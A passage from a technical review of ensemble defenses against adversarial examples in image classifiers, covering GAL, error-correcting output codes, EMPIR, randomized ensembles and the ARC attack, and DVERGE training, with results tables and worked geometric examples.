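| GAL | 84.0 | 58.4 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 70.9 | 79.6 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Both | 84.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |

GAL raised accuracy under MIM from 10.2% to 50.0% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by almost five points. An ensemble of mixed architectures improved from 10.6% to 42.4% under the same attack and lost only 1.5 points on unaltered images.

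The gains shrank at epsilon 0.09. Accuracy under MIM rose from 6.3% to 11.7% for the ResNet-20s and from 5.9% to 7.1% for the mixed ensemble. For five small convolutional networks, it rose only from 7.4% to 7.5%.

Some of the improvement may come from noise in the training data rather than from GAL. Kariyappa and Qureshi added copies of the training images with random noise so that the gradients would differ around each image as well as at it. They describe this step only for the diverse ensembles. Training an ordinary ensemble on the same noisy images would have separated the effect of GAL from that of the noise.

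The table also compares GAL with ensemble adversarial training, for which Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the members on FGSM examples from a fixed network with the target's architecture. This method alone beat GAL alone under every attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only one point. Adding GAL to it raised accuracy under MIM by 7.6 points at epsilon 0.03 and by 16.9 points at 0.09, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.2 points. GAL therefore provides some robustness that training on the transferred examples does not.

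Two further measurements suggest that the penalty changed the gradients as intended. Coherence was lower in ensembles trained with GAL, with or without the transferred examples. Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested sets of 4 to 64 directions, at right angles to one another and all at the same angle to the sign of the loss gradient, and found that fewer of them fooled the GAL ensemble. But this test uses the ensemble's gradient to choose the directions, so it can miss other adversarial directions if that gradient is misleading.

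### Later tests by other groups

*DVERGE* tested GAL more strictly. Each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had 30 adversarial versions, made with several attacks on three ordinary ensembles, and the target had to classify all 30 correctly. An ordinary ensemble scored 0% at epsilon 0.03. GAL ensembles still had a clear advantage, but it shrank when the attacker trained the surrogates with GAL too:

| Members in the GAL ensemble | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained with GAL |
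|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 21.7% | 5.4% |

Kariyappa and Qureshi had left attacks from diverse surrogates to future work. An attacker using such a surrogate needs to know how the target's owner trained it, but doesn't need access to its parameters. Changing the surrogate had a smaller effect at epsilon 0.01, where it lowered the three-member ensemble's accuracy from 76.6% to 67.8%.

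Larger ensembles did worse at 0.03, although adding members should help if their weaknesses are independent. This may be partly because the average cosine between eight gradients cannot go below −0.14, while for three it can reach −0.5.

The same study measured the transfer rate within ensembles, which Kariyappa and Qureshi had not reported. In a three-member GAL ensemble, more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between the first and second members, compared with 60–70% within an ADP ensemble, even though ADP did much worse against outside surrogates. GAL may have made the members less like ordinary networks without making them all less like one another, which would also explain why surrogates trained with GAL were more effective.

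The form of the penalty allows such an arrangement. If two of three members have identical gradients and the third is exactly opposed to both, GAL is 1.24. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.21, a typical value for ordinary networks in one experiment described below, GAL is 1.31. The first ensemble therefore has the lower loss, even though two of its members share the same weakness. This is only a possible explanation, because the transfer test did not measure the gradients. *TRS* (2021) also found high transfer between GAL members and attributes it to the lack of any constraint on how quickly the gradients change around an image. It also proves that gradients at right angles are not enough to ensure low transfer, as discussed later.

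Scores also depend on how a test combines its attacks. *TRS* reports that, at epsilon 0.05, a three-member GAL ensemble has between 29.2% and 36.2% accuracy under three advanced transfer attacks run separately. In the same study's main transfer test, which counts an image as broken if any of 18 attempts succeeds, the accuracy is 11.3%.

Transfer attacks have also improved. The 2019 tests weighted each surrogate's loss equally. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews newer methods that adjust the weights or the averaged gradient to reduce conflicts between surrogates, and reports high success rates for them. It also reports that carefully controlled diversity among the surrogates can make attacks transfer better, a possibility that Kariyappa and Qureshi had raised.

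Diverging gradients are still used as a defense. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several filters so that their gradients differ. It finds that examples made for one filter with PGD at 4/255 do not easily fool another, but this again tests transfer only within the ensemble.

### What right angles cost an attacker

A made-up example shows how much protection misaligned gradients can give. Suppose an image has two pixels and each of two linear members classifies it correctly as long as its margin is positive:

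$$m_i(d)=1-w_i\cdot d.$$

Here $d$ is the perturbation and $w_i$ is the direction that harms member $i$ most. The combined output is the average of the two margins. The table gives the smallest perturbation that brings a margin to zero. "Size" is the largest change to either pixel, and "length" is the Euclidean length.

| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | To break member 1 | To break the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | size 1, length 1 | size 1, length 1.41 |
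| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | size 0.5, length 0.71 | size 1, length 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | size 1, length 1 | impossible |

The first row is a small version of the earlier example in which each member responds to a different half of the image. The attack $d=(1,0)$ breaks only member 1, but $d=(1,1)$ breaks both without changing any pixel by a larger amount. Under the usual limit on each pixel, the right angle between the gradients therefore doesn't help the defender. If the limit were on Euclidean length, the attacker would need a perturbation $\sqrt2$ times as long to break both.

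The gradients in the second row are also at right angles, but both members respond to both pixels, and they respond to the second pixel in opposite directions. Breaking member 1 alone takes a change of size 0.5, $d=(0.5,0.5)$, which has no effect on member 2. Breaking the average takes $d=(1,0)$, which is twice the size. So although the cosine is zero in both rows, the ensemble gives no protection in the first and doubles the required change in the second. For two gradients over thousands of pixels with random, unrelated entries, breaking the average under a per-pixel limit would take a change about $\sqrt2$ times as large as breaking one member.

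Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, pointed out that an attack on both members follows their average gradient. They wrote that putting the members' gradients at right angles can at most double the perturbation an attacker needs. The doubling applies to the factor multiplying the average gradient. That average is shorter than either member's gradient, so the perturbation's Euclidean length grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

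Ordinary networks' gradients are also only weakly aligned. Adam and colleagues measured the gradients of the true label's probability in pairs of small networks trained on MNIST and found an average cosine of 0.21. In a linear ensemble of $N$ members whose gradients have equal length and pairwise cosine $c$, making the gradients orthogonal multiplies the Euclidean length of the smallest successful attack by $\sqrt{1+(N-1)c}$. With $c=0.21$, the attack has to be 10% longer for two members and 36% longer for five.

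Cosine similarity leaves out gradient length, which also affects transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that attacks on a surrogate and a target are more similar when the two models' gradients are better aligned. But it calls alignment only a relative measure of transfer, because the size of the target's gradients also matters. Adam and colleagues showed this by training pairs of networks to have gradients of different lengths, 0.1 and 7.0 in the most extreme case. Adversarial examples made on the network with short gradients fooled the other 77% of the time, while only 14% transferred in the opposite direction. A cosine penalty doesn't account for this difference because cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

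### Opposed gradients

The last row of the table shows the case that Kariyappa and Qureshi considered ideal for two members. Any change that lowers one margin raises the other by the same amount, so the average stays at 1. Adam and colleagues proved a similar result for small steps. When two gradients have equal length and point in exactly opposite directions, no weighted average of them gives a direction that lowers both members' confidence.

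However, the averaged score also stays the same when the image really changes along that direction. Suppose that moving the first pixel far enough really turns a picture of a dog into one of a cat. Member 1's output shifts toward "cat", but member 2's shifts further toward "dog", so the average still favors "dog". To classify well, an ensemble needs members whose outputs shift the same way for at least some changes to the image. *TRS* makes a related objection, that GAL's optimum for two members makes them contradictory rather than diverse. The TRS penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles.

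The same problem occurs in larger ensembles. When $N$ gradients of equal length reach the lowest possible average pairwise cosine, they add up to zero, and the averaged loss has no direction of steepest increase. This would protect a linear ensemble, but a neural network's gradients change a short distance from the input, so a near-zero average can also cause gradient masking. White-box attacks that account for this masking did far more damage to GAL ensembles, as a later section describes.

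To compare the arrangements, Adam and colleagues trained 20 pairs of networks on MNIST for each one, keeping the gradients within a pair similar in length so that they differed mainly in angle. The BIM attack used an epsilon of 1.0, which lets any pixel take any value. This is far beyond a realistic attack, but they wanted enough successful attacks to make differences in transfer visible.

Without a penalty, about 29% of the adversarial examples transferred. The rate fell to 12.5% when the gradients were at right angles, but rose to 46% when they were nearly opposed and 73% when they were parallel. Under the C&W attack, the rate was about 5% without a penalty, 2% with gradients at right angles and 47% with nearly opposed gradients.

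The result for opposed gradients surprised Adam and colleagues, who offered two explanations. The first is that the gradients were not quite opposed, since their average cosine was −0.89. The second is that a long attack may move the image so far that the second member's confidence rises, peaks and then falls until that member is wrong. The large epsilon is consistent with the second explanation, and opposed gradients might do better against smaller perturbations. The cosine at the original image is a poor predictor of what happens far from it.

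### Counting the directions that harm every member

A year later, Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a measure for the whole ensemble instead of for pairs. Their gradient diversity rating is the share of all directions in which a small step lowers every member's confidence in the true label. If $f_i(x)$ is member $i$'s confidence in that label, the share at one image is

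$$R(x)=\Pr_{v}\big[\,v\cdot\nabla f_i(x)<0 \text{ for every } i\,\big],$$

where $v$ is a random direction, and the rating is the average of $R$ over a test set. Lower is better. A single network scores 0.5, because half of all directions lower its confidence, and so does any number of identical copies. For two members whose gradients form an angle $\theta$ (in radians),

$$R(x)=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

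which gives 0.25 at right angles and 0 for exact opposition. For $N$ members with all gradients at right angles, the share is $1/2^N$. Exact calculation becomes hard from five members upward, but sampling random directions gives an estimate.

Adam and Speciel used this geometry to criticize GAL. They argued that penalizing pairwise cosines needlessly forces the gradients toward one symmetrical arrangement. As the ensemble grows, the angles in that arrangement approach right angles, which they expect between the gradients of independently trained networks anyway. That expectation seems overstated, since ordinary networks in the earlier MNIST experiment were still somewhat aligned, with an average cosine of 0.21.

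To test the rating, Adam and Speciel trained five ensembles of three networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, they trained three of the five ensembles with a penalty on aligned gradients. They then recombined the networks into further ensembles with a range of ratings and attacked these with FGSM, PGD and MIM. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to be harder to fool, both in absolute terms and relative to their own members. The relative measure was the attack's success rate against the ensemble divided by the product of its success rates against each member.

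The evidence for this correlation is a visible trend in plots, with no reported coefficient. The points are not independent because the recombined ensembles share networks. The PGD and MIM attacks ran on only 500 images. At larger epsilons, PGD usually succeeded whether or not training had penalized aligned gradients.

The definition of success also favors the defense, because an attack counted only if all three members gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote or an average can fail when fewer members are fooled. The correlation therefore supports the claim that misaligned gradients make unanimous errors rarer, which would be useful for detecting attacks through disagreement, but it does not show that the combined output is robust.

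An ensemble with a low rating can also be easy to attack, because the attacker does not choose directions at random. With five gradients at right angles, only about 3% of directions lower every member's confidence, but the direction opposite to the gradients' sum is always one of them, and an attacker who knows the gradients can compute it directly. The rating also does not measure how far the attacker must move the input. In an example from Adam and Speciel, three copies of one adversarially trained network score 0.5 and three ordinary networks score about 0.125, but the three copies may well be harder to fool.

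## Diversity built into the design: code words, low precision and random choice of member

ADP and GAL start with members of the same kind, train them all on the same task, and use a penalty to make them differ. Other researchers built the differences into the design. Some gave each member a different question about the image, and some stored the members' parameters at different precision. Others trained one member on the attacks that fool another, then picked between the two at random. Each group reported higher accuracy under white-box attack, and in each case a later attack removed most or all of the improvement.

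### A code word for each class

An ordinary ten-class classifier has ten outputs and learns to make one of them 1 and the rest 0. The target for each class is a code word with a single 1, so any two code words differ in only two places. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) uses code words that differ in more places. The idea comes from coding theory, where such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message after noise has changed some of its bits.

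A small code for four classes might use seven bits, written here as + and −:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| cat | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| truck | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| ship | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Each column splits the classes into two groups. For example, bit 1 separates dogs from everything else, and bit 5 separates animals from vehicles. If each member learns a different column, no two members have the same task, which should make it harder for an attack on one to fool another. Any two rows differ in four places, the most possible for four seven-bit code words.

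Let $z_i(x)$ be the logit for bit $i$. The function tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and the ensemble compares the resulting list of numbers with the code word $C_k$ of each class:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\max\big(t(x)\cdot C_k,\,0\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(t(x)\cdot C_j,\,0\big)},\qquad t_i(x)=\tanh z_i(x).$$

If all seven bits are right for a picture of a dog, the product is 7 for "dog" and −1 for each other class, so "dog" gets a probability of 1. An attacker who flips bit 5 lowers this to 0.71. Flipping bit 1 as well produces a tie between "dog", "truck" and "ship". If the attacker also flips bit 6, "truck" gets 0.71 and the answer is wrong.

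For CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami took their code words from Hadamard matrices, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their places. Four networks with no shared parameters each produced a quarter of the bits. Verma and Swami added no diversity penalty because they considered the difference in the networks' tasks sufficient.

They argued that an attacker has to move the logits further to reach another code word, and must therefore change the image more. This assumes that the logits are about as sensitive to the image as those of an ordinary network, which they had found on several datasets. But the argument is incomplete, because it considers only how far the logits must move in total, and a single change to the image can move many logits at once.

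The reported accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, included the following. PGD used an epsilon of 0.031.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary code and softmax | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6 | 9.9 |
| Two networks, ordinary code | 87.7 | 10.0 |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1 | 57.4 |
| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6 | 60.1 |
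| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 |

The code alone and the separate networks alone each added about three points under PGD, while the two together added more than 44. The gain from 16 to 32 bits is also hard to attribute to the code. A Hadamard matrix is usually built by placing copies of a smaller one side by side. If Verma and Swami built theirs this way and used the first ten rows, as they describe, the 32-bit code words are the 16-bit ones written twice and add no new tasks.

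### How the arithmetic hid the attack

Verma and Swami denied that their defense relied on gradient masking. Their "crucial evidence" was that accuracy fell as epsilon grew. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at an epsilon of 0.5. At that epsilon, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples that existed.

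They found a likely cause in the code. The program squeezed each logit into a fixed range with tanh, merged the results, took a logarithm and applied softmax. The attack's loss then took another logarithm. Softmax mathematically undoes the first logarithm, but computing the whole chain is numerically unstable. For a logit of 10, tanh is about $1-4\times10^{-9}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope for that bit is then zero, which stalls PGD. The logarithms add to the instability because a confident prediction gives the wrong classes probabilities at or near zero, where the logarithm approaches minus infinity.

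Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the extra logarithm from the version they attacked. The score of each class is then in effect a plain sum of logits, with signs given by the code word:

$$s_k(x)=\sum_i C_{k,i}\,z_i(x).$$

They also replaced the usual loss with a margin loss, which lowers the gap between the true class and its closest rival, $s_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}s_k(x)$, and does not flatten out when the networks are confident. These changes alone reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%.

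They then aimed PGD at each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class. An image counted as broken if it was misclassified at any of the 100 steps of any run, even if a later step undid it. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the reported 57%. Although the members had different tasks, a single small perturbation could still flip enough bits to change the prediction for nearly every image.

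Later work kept the approach and tried to make the members' tasks more distinct. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) uses a code matrix whose most similar columns are as far apart as possible, to stop attacks from transferring between members, and trains all members jointly. It reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy than Verma and Swami's method under white-box attack on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Verma and Swami's method had almost no robustness once the attack worked properly. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the output codes instead of fixing them in advance.

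### Members with low precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, varied the number of bits that each member uses to store its numbers. Most networks use 32. A network limited to $k$ bits rounds a value $v$ between 0 and 1 to one of $2^k$ levels:

$$\mathrm{quantize}_k(v)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,v\big)}{2^k-1}.$$

With two bits, the only levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Earlier studies had found that low-precision networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones but are less accurate on unaltered images. One suggested explanation is that rounding removes small changes. Another possible explanation is gradient masking, because a rounded function is flat except where it jumps, so its true gradient is useless to PGD. Such an attack has to ignore the rounding when it computes gradients, and Sen and colleagues' code included an approximation of this kind.

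The ensemble combined one 32-bit network with two low-precision networks and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, one low-precision member stored its weights with four bits and the other with two, and both used two bits for the values passed between layers. The members started training from different random parameters. Because low-precision arithmetic needs fewer resources, the two extra members added less than 25% to computation and memory.

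Sen and colleagues reported that average accuracy over four white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.6% for a single ordinary network to 26.8% for the ensemble. More than half of this gain came from the C&W attack, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 48.5%. Under PGD at an epsilon of 0.1, accuracy rose only from 10.7% to 13.6%. The 10.7% baseline looks suspicious, since a perturbation this large should bring an undefended network close to 0%, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

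A majority vote has no useful gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class. This concentrates the attack on members it has yet to fool. But once a perturbation fools one member, that member drops out of the calculation, and the next step can make it correct again. This weakens the attack, because it has to fool two of the three members at the same time.

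Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the ordinary loss of the resulting single classifier. At an epsilon of 0.031, less than a third of the original, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 1.5%.

They knew that this loss did not match the vote. If two members narrowly favor a wrong class and the third gives the true one a probability near 1, the vote is wrong but the average is still right, so judged by the loss, the attack appears to have failed. The mismatch hardly mattered for EMPIR, because most images had perturbations that harmed all the members together. It matters much more when the ensemble uses only one member at a time.

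### Choosing a member at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed an ensemble that neither averages nor votes. For each query it picks one member at random and returns that member's answer. If it picks member $i$ with probability $q_i$, its expected accuracy on a perturbed image is

$$A(\delta)=\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf 1\big[f_i(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

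The attacker may know every member and every probability, but cannot know which member will answer.

The case for randomizing comes from game theory. Pinot and colleagues model the defender's choice of classifier and the attacker's choice of perturbations as a zero-sum game. They assume that the attacker incurs at least a small penalty, either for each image changed or for the size of the change. The attacker therefore moves only images near the decision boundary, and only just far enough to cross it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those images land, which makes a different attack optimal. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed strategies is stable, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee against such an attacker.

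Pinot and colleagues' method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), builds a mixture of two networks. The first learns by ordinary adversarial training. The second learns from adversarial examples made against the first, so it learns to classify the images that the first gets wrong. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. To account for the random choice of network, their attack followed the gradient of the average loss, $\sum_i q_i L_i$.

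### Why the average loss misleads the attacker

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can miss perturbations that lower the expected accuracy. Their proof uses two equally likely linear members with opposite gradients. In a version with one pixel, the members' margins after a change $d$ are

$$m_1=1-d,\qquad m_2=1+d,$$

and each member is correct while its margin is positive. Suppose the limit on $d$ is 2. Setting $d=2$ gives margins of −1 and 3. Only member 1 is now wrong, but it answers half the queries, so expected accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. PGD on the average loss, started at $d=0$, never moves. The two gradients are equal and opposite there, so their average is zero, and the attack reports an accuracy of 100%.

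As in the earlier example, opposed gradients really do protect an ensemble that averages these margins. With random choice, they only hide the attack.

A random starting point would solve the problem in this example, but better optimization does not help in general, because the largest average loss may belong to the wrong perturbation. Take two pixels, with margins $m_1=1-d_1$ and $m_2=1-d_2$, and limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1.2. With the usual logistic loss, two candidates compare as follows:

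| Perturbation | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

The first perturbation maximizes the average loss but fools neither member. The second has a lower average loss but fools one member. Perfectly optimizing the average loss would therefore produce the first perturbation, and the ensemble would appear robust.

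Dbouk and Shanbhag observed the same effect in real networks. PGD on the average loss left a BAT ensemble of two ResNet-20s with 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Running the attack from ten random starts and keeping the result with the highest loss should have strengthened it, but accuracy rose to 63.0%.

### The ARC attack

Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the members one at a time and checks which of them each candidate perturbation actually fools. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe the following procedure:

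1. Start with no perturbation, and order the members from the most to the least likely.
2. Take a member and treat its scores as linear around the current image. For each class $j$ other than the one it currently predicts, estimate the distance to the boundary as $\zeta_j=|h_j|/\|\nabla h_j\|$, where $h_j$ is the gap between the two scores. (For a limit on each pixel, the norm is the sum of absolute values.) Select the nearest boundary, at distance $\zeta$, and the direction $g$ that reaches it fastest.
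3. Let $s$ be the step built up so far in this round. Add $\beta g$ to it and rescale the result to a fixed size $\eta$. If the boundary is within reach, $\beta$ is large enough to fool the member even if $s$ points the other way, provided that the member really is linear.
4. Bring the total perturbation back within epsilon and compute the expected accuracy. Keep the new step only if accuracy has not risen.
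5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining members. Then add the finished step to the perturbation, again only if accuracy has not risen, and begin another round.

For the first member in a round, or one whose boundary is too far away, $\beta=\eta$. Otherwise, with $v$ as the gradient of the score gap for the nearest boundary and $\rho$ as a small positive constant,

$$\beta=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\zeta}\left|\frac{v\cdot s}{\|v\|}+\zeta\right|+\rho .$$

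In the two-pixel example, ARC starts with member 1, finds the perturbation (1.2, 0), and lowers expected accuracy to 50%. No attack of that length can do better, because fooling both members requires a length of 1.41. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for two-class linear members that are all initially correct, ARC always finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy if one exists. They do not prove that it finds the most damaging one, and there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

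### What remained of the gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles on four datasets. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Epsilon was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. The single network in this table is the ensemble's first member, and accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | BAT ensemble, PGD on average loss | BAT ensemble, ARC |
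|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The apparent gain of about 15 points on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Results were similar for four other network designs, where accuracy was 14 to 15 points lower under ARC than under PGD on the average loss.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also conclude that the ensembles are more vulnerable than a single network. They cite a deficit of about five points on CIFAR-10, but that figure compares the ensemble under ARC with the single network under PGD. When ARC attacks both, the ensemble is 1.7 points behind on CIFAR-10 and three points ahead on SVHN. The conclusion is better supported for perturbations limited in Euclidean length, where the ensemble was three to six points behind under ARC on all four datasets.

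A simple calculation could have exposed the original overestimate. The ensemble picked its first member about 90% of the time, and PGD against that member alone reduced the member's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.7%. Even if the second member classified every attacked image correctly, the ensemble's expected accuracy would be only $0.9\times45.7+0.1\times100\approx51.1$%. Yet the attack designed for the ensemble left it with 61.1% accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirmed that when the first member is chosen at least 80% of the time, attacking it alone works better than any of the averaged attacks they tried.

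The second member contributed little because it had no robustness of its own. It correctly classified 77.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and most adversarial examples made against the first member, but none of those made against itself. Under ARC, the best policy on CIFAR-10 was to use the first member every time.

### When random choice can help

Game theory can show that good mixtures of classifiers exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a given training method will find one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the earlier result to a game in which both sides may randomize. It proves that this game always has approximate equilibria, which are pairs of random strategies where neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by switching. It also proposes a way to learn a mixture of a finite number of classifiers, using an entropy term to make the best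 mixture easier to approximate.

How much a mixture gains depends on which members an attacker can fool together. This is easy to work out for two members, the first chosen with probability $q\ge\tfrac12$. Let $u_1$ be the share of images on which an attack can fool only member 1, and $u_2$ the share on which it can fool only member 2. Let $c$ be the share on which it can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation. Compared with using member 1 every time, the mixture's worst-case accuracy changes by

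$$(1-q)\,(c+u_1-u_2).$$

The formula omits images on which one perturbation fools both members, because the mixture fails on them just as member 1 does. If the members are equally robust, $u_1=u_2$ and the mixture gains only from the images counted in $c$.

For the BAT ensemble on CIFAR-10, an attack can always fool the second member, so $u_1=0$. The first member withstood ARC on 42.4% of images, so $u_2=42.4$%. The mixture would therefore help only if $c$ exceeded 42.4%, but ARC's result corresponds to a $c$ of about 26%. The formula also makes the three-point advantage on SVHN doubtful, because $u_2$ is 49.0% on that dataset, which limits $c$ to 51.0% and the gain to one point. ARC must have missed some successful attacks on that ensemble.

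Training a robust second member avoids the large penalty from $u_2$, but the benefit is still small. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. Each had a robust accuracy of about 62% under a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. Choosing at random among all eight raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points over a single network.

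Another random mixture used three members trained with DVERGE, which directly targets low transfer. Each member was correct on about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. If no perturbation could fool more than one member, the mixture's expected accuracy would be close to 67%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. ARC's perturbations fooled about 2.6 of the three members on average, even though examples made for one member rarely fooled another.

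## Training members on each other's weaknesses: DVERGE

ADP penalizes similar predictions and GAL penalizes aligned gradients to try to stop adversarial examples from transferring between members. Huanrui Yang and colleagues' *DVERGE* (2020), short for Diversifying Vulnerabilities for Enhanced Robust Generation of Ensembles, trains members on the adversarial examples themselves. At every training step, it alters images to exploit one member's weaknesses and trains the other members to classify them correctly. It aims for an ensemble that resists transfer attacks and stays accurate on unaltered images, even if each member is easy to fool on its own.

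### Copying one image's features into another

DVERGE builds on a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that separately trained networks share weaknesses because they learn similar non-robust features. To isolate the features a network used, the researchers recorded the outputs of its last hidden layer for a target image, then altered an unrelated image until it produced similar outputs. When the network was ordinarily trained, the altered image still tended to look like the unrelated one. New networks trained on these altered images with the targets' labels became accurate on ordinary images but had almost no robustness. The alterations must therefore have carried mostly non-robust features.

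Yang and colleagues call this step feature distillation and limit how far it can change the image. Take a target image $x$ with label $y$ and an unrelated source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$, both drawn at random from the training set. Let $f_i^l(x)$ be the output of layer $l$ of member $i$, before the activation function. The distilled image is

$$x'_i=\arg\min_z \big\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

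PGD with momentum finds an approximate solution in ten steps. If the source image shows a dog and the target shows a truck, the distilled image still looks like a dog to a person. But layer $l$ of member $i$ produces similar features for the distilled image and the truck, so the member is likely to classify it as a truck. The distilled image is therefore an adversarial example, made by matching hidden features rather than by raising the loss.

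A larger epsilon allows a closer match. In a test with two ordinary ResNet-20s, the average distance between the distilled image's features and the target's fell from 1.06 at an epsilon of 0.03 to 0.70 at 0.07. The images also misled the second network, which was not used to make them. Its average loss for the source's label was 1.7 at the smaller epsilon and 4.7 at the larger one. A loss of 4.7 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.9%.

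### From a measure of diversity to a training loss

If an image distilled from one member also makes another answer "truck", the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues measure the diversity of two members by how badly each fits the target's label on the other's distilled images:

$$d(f_i,f_j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x'_j,y)+L_j(x'_i,y)\big].$$

Here $L_j(x'_i,y)$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that member $j$ assigns to "truck". The average is over random targets, sources and layers.

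The obvious next step is to add this measure to the training loss with a minus sign:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x,y)\big]-\alpha\sum_{j\ne i} d(f_i,f_j).$$

But the cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability of "truck" approaches zero. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 23 at $10^{-10}$. Training could therefore keep lowering the total indefinitely by shrinking probabilities that are already negligible, until this outweighs ordinary classification. The measure also doesn't depend on what the member answers instead of "truck", so a member that calls the altered dog a frog scores as well as one that gets it right.

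Yang and colleagues avoid both problems by training each member to give the distilled image its source label:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_i(x,y)+\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}L_i(x'_j,y_s)\Big].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Lowering it also raises diversity when the source and target belong to different classes. A member that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 can give "truck" at most 0.01, so its loss for "truck" is at least 4.6.

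They then drop the first term. A distilled image lies within epsilon of its source, so a member that learns to classify one mostly learns to classify the other as well. The final loss for member $i$ is

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}L_i(x'_j,y_s).$$

### One training step with three members

The members first learn from unaltered images in the ordinary way, so that they have useful features to distill. Each pass through the training set then uses one of the network's 20 layers, chosen at random. Suppose that members A, B and C receive the truck as target and the dog as source. One step proceeds as follows:

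1. Alter the dog within epsilon until layer $l$ of A responds as it does to the truck. Do the same separately for B and C, starting from the original dog each time. This gives three distilled images.
2. Update A on the images distilled from B and C, both labeled "dog".
3. Update B on the images distilled from A and C, and C on those distilled from A and B, with the same label.

No member trains on its own distilled image. If A and B both treat a faint texture as a sign of a truck, the image distilled from B is likely to contain that texture under the label "dog", which teaches A to disregard it. A texture that only A relies on should appear mainly in the image distilled from A, so training does little to stop A from using it.

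With three members, distillation takes 30 gradient computations per batch and the updates take six. With eight members, distillation takes 80 and the updates take 56, because each member trains on images from all the others. Training three ResNet-20s with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, three more than with GAL. It took one hour less than adversarial training because distillation only needs the network up to the chosen layer. ADP took two hours. Three of the paper's four reviewers wanted *DVERGE* to be more explicit about how much computing the method needs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shorter schedule may be enough, since transfer between members falls early in training.

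### How it differs from adversarial training

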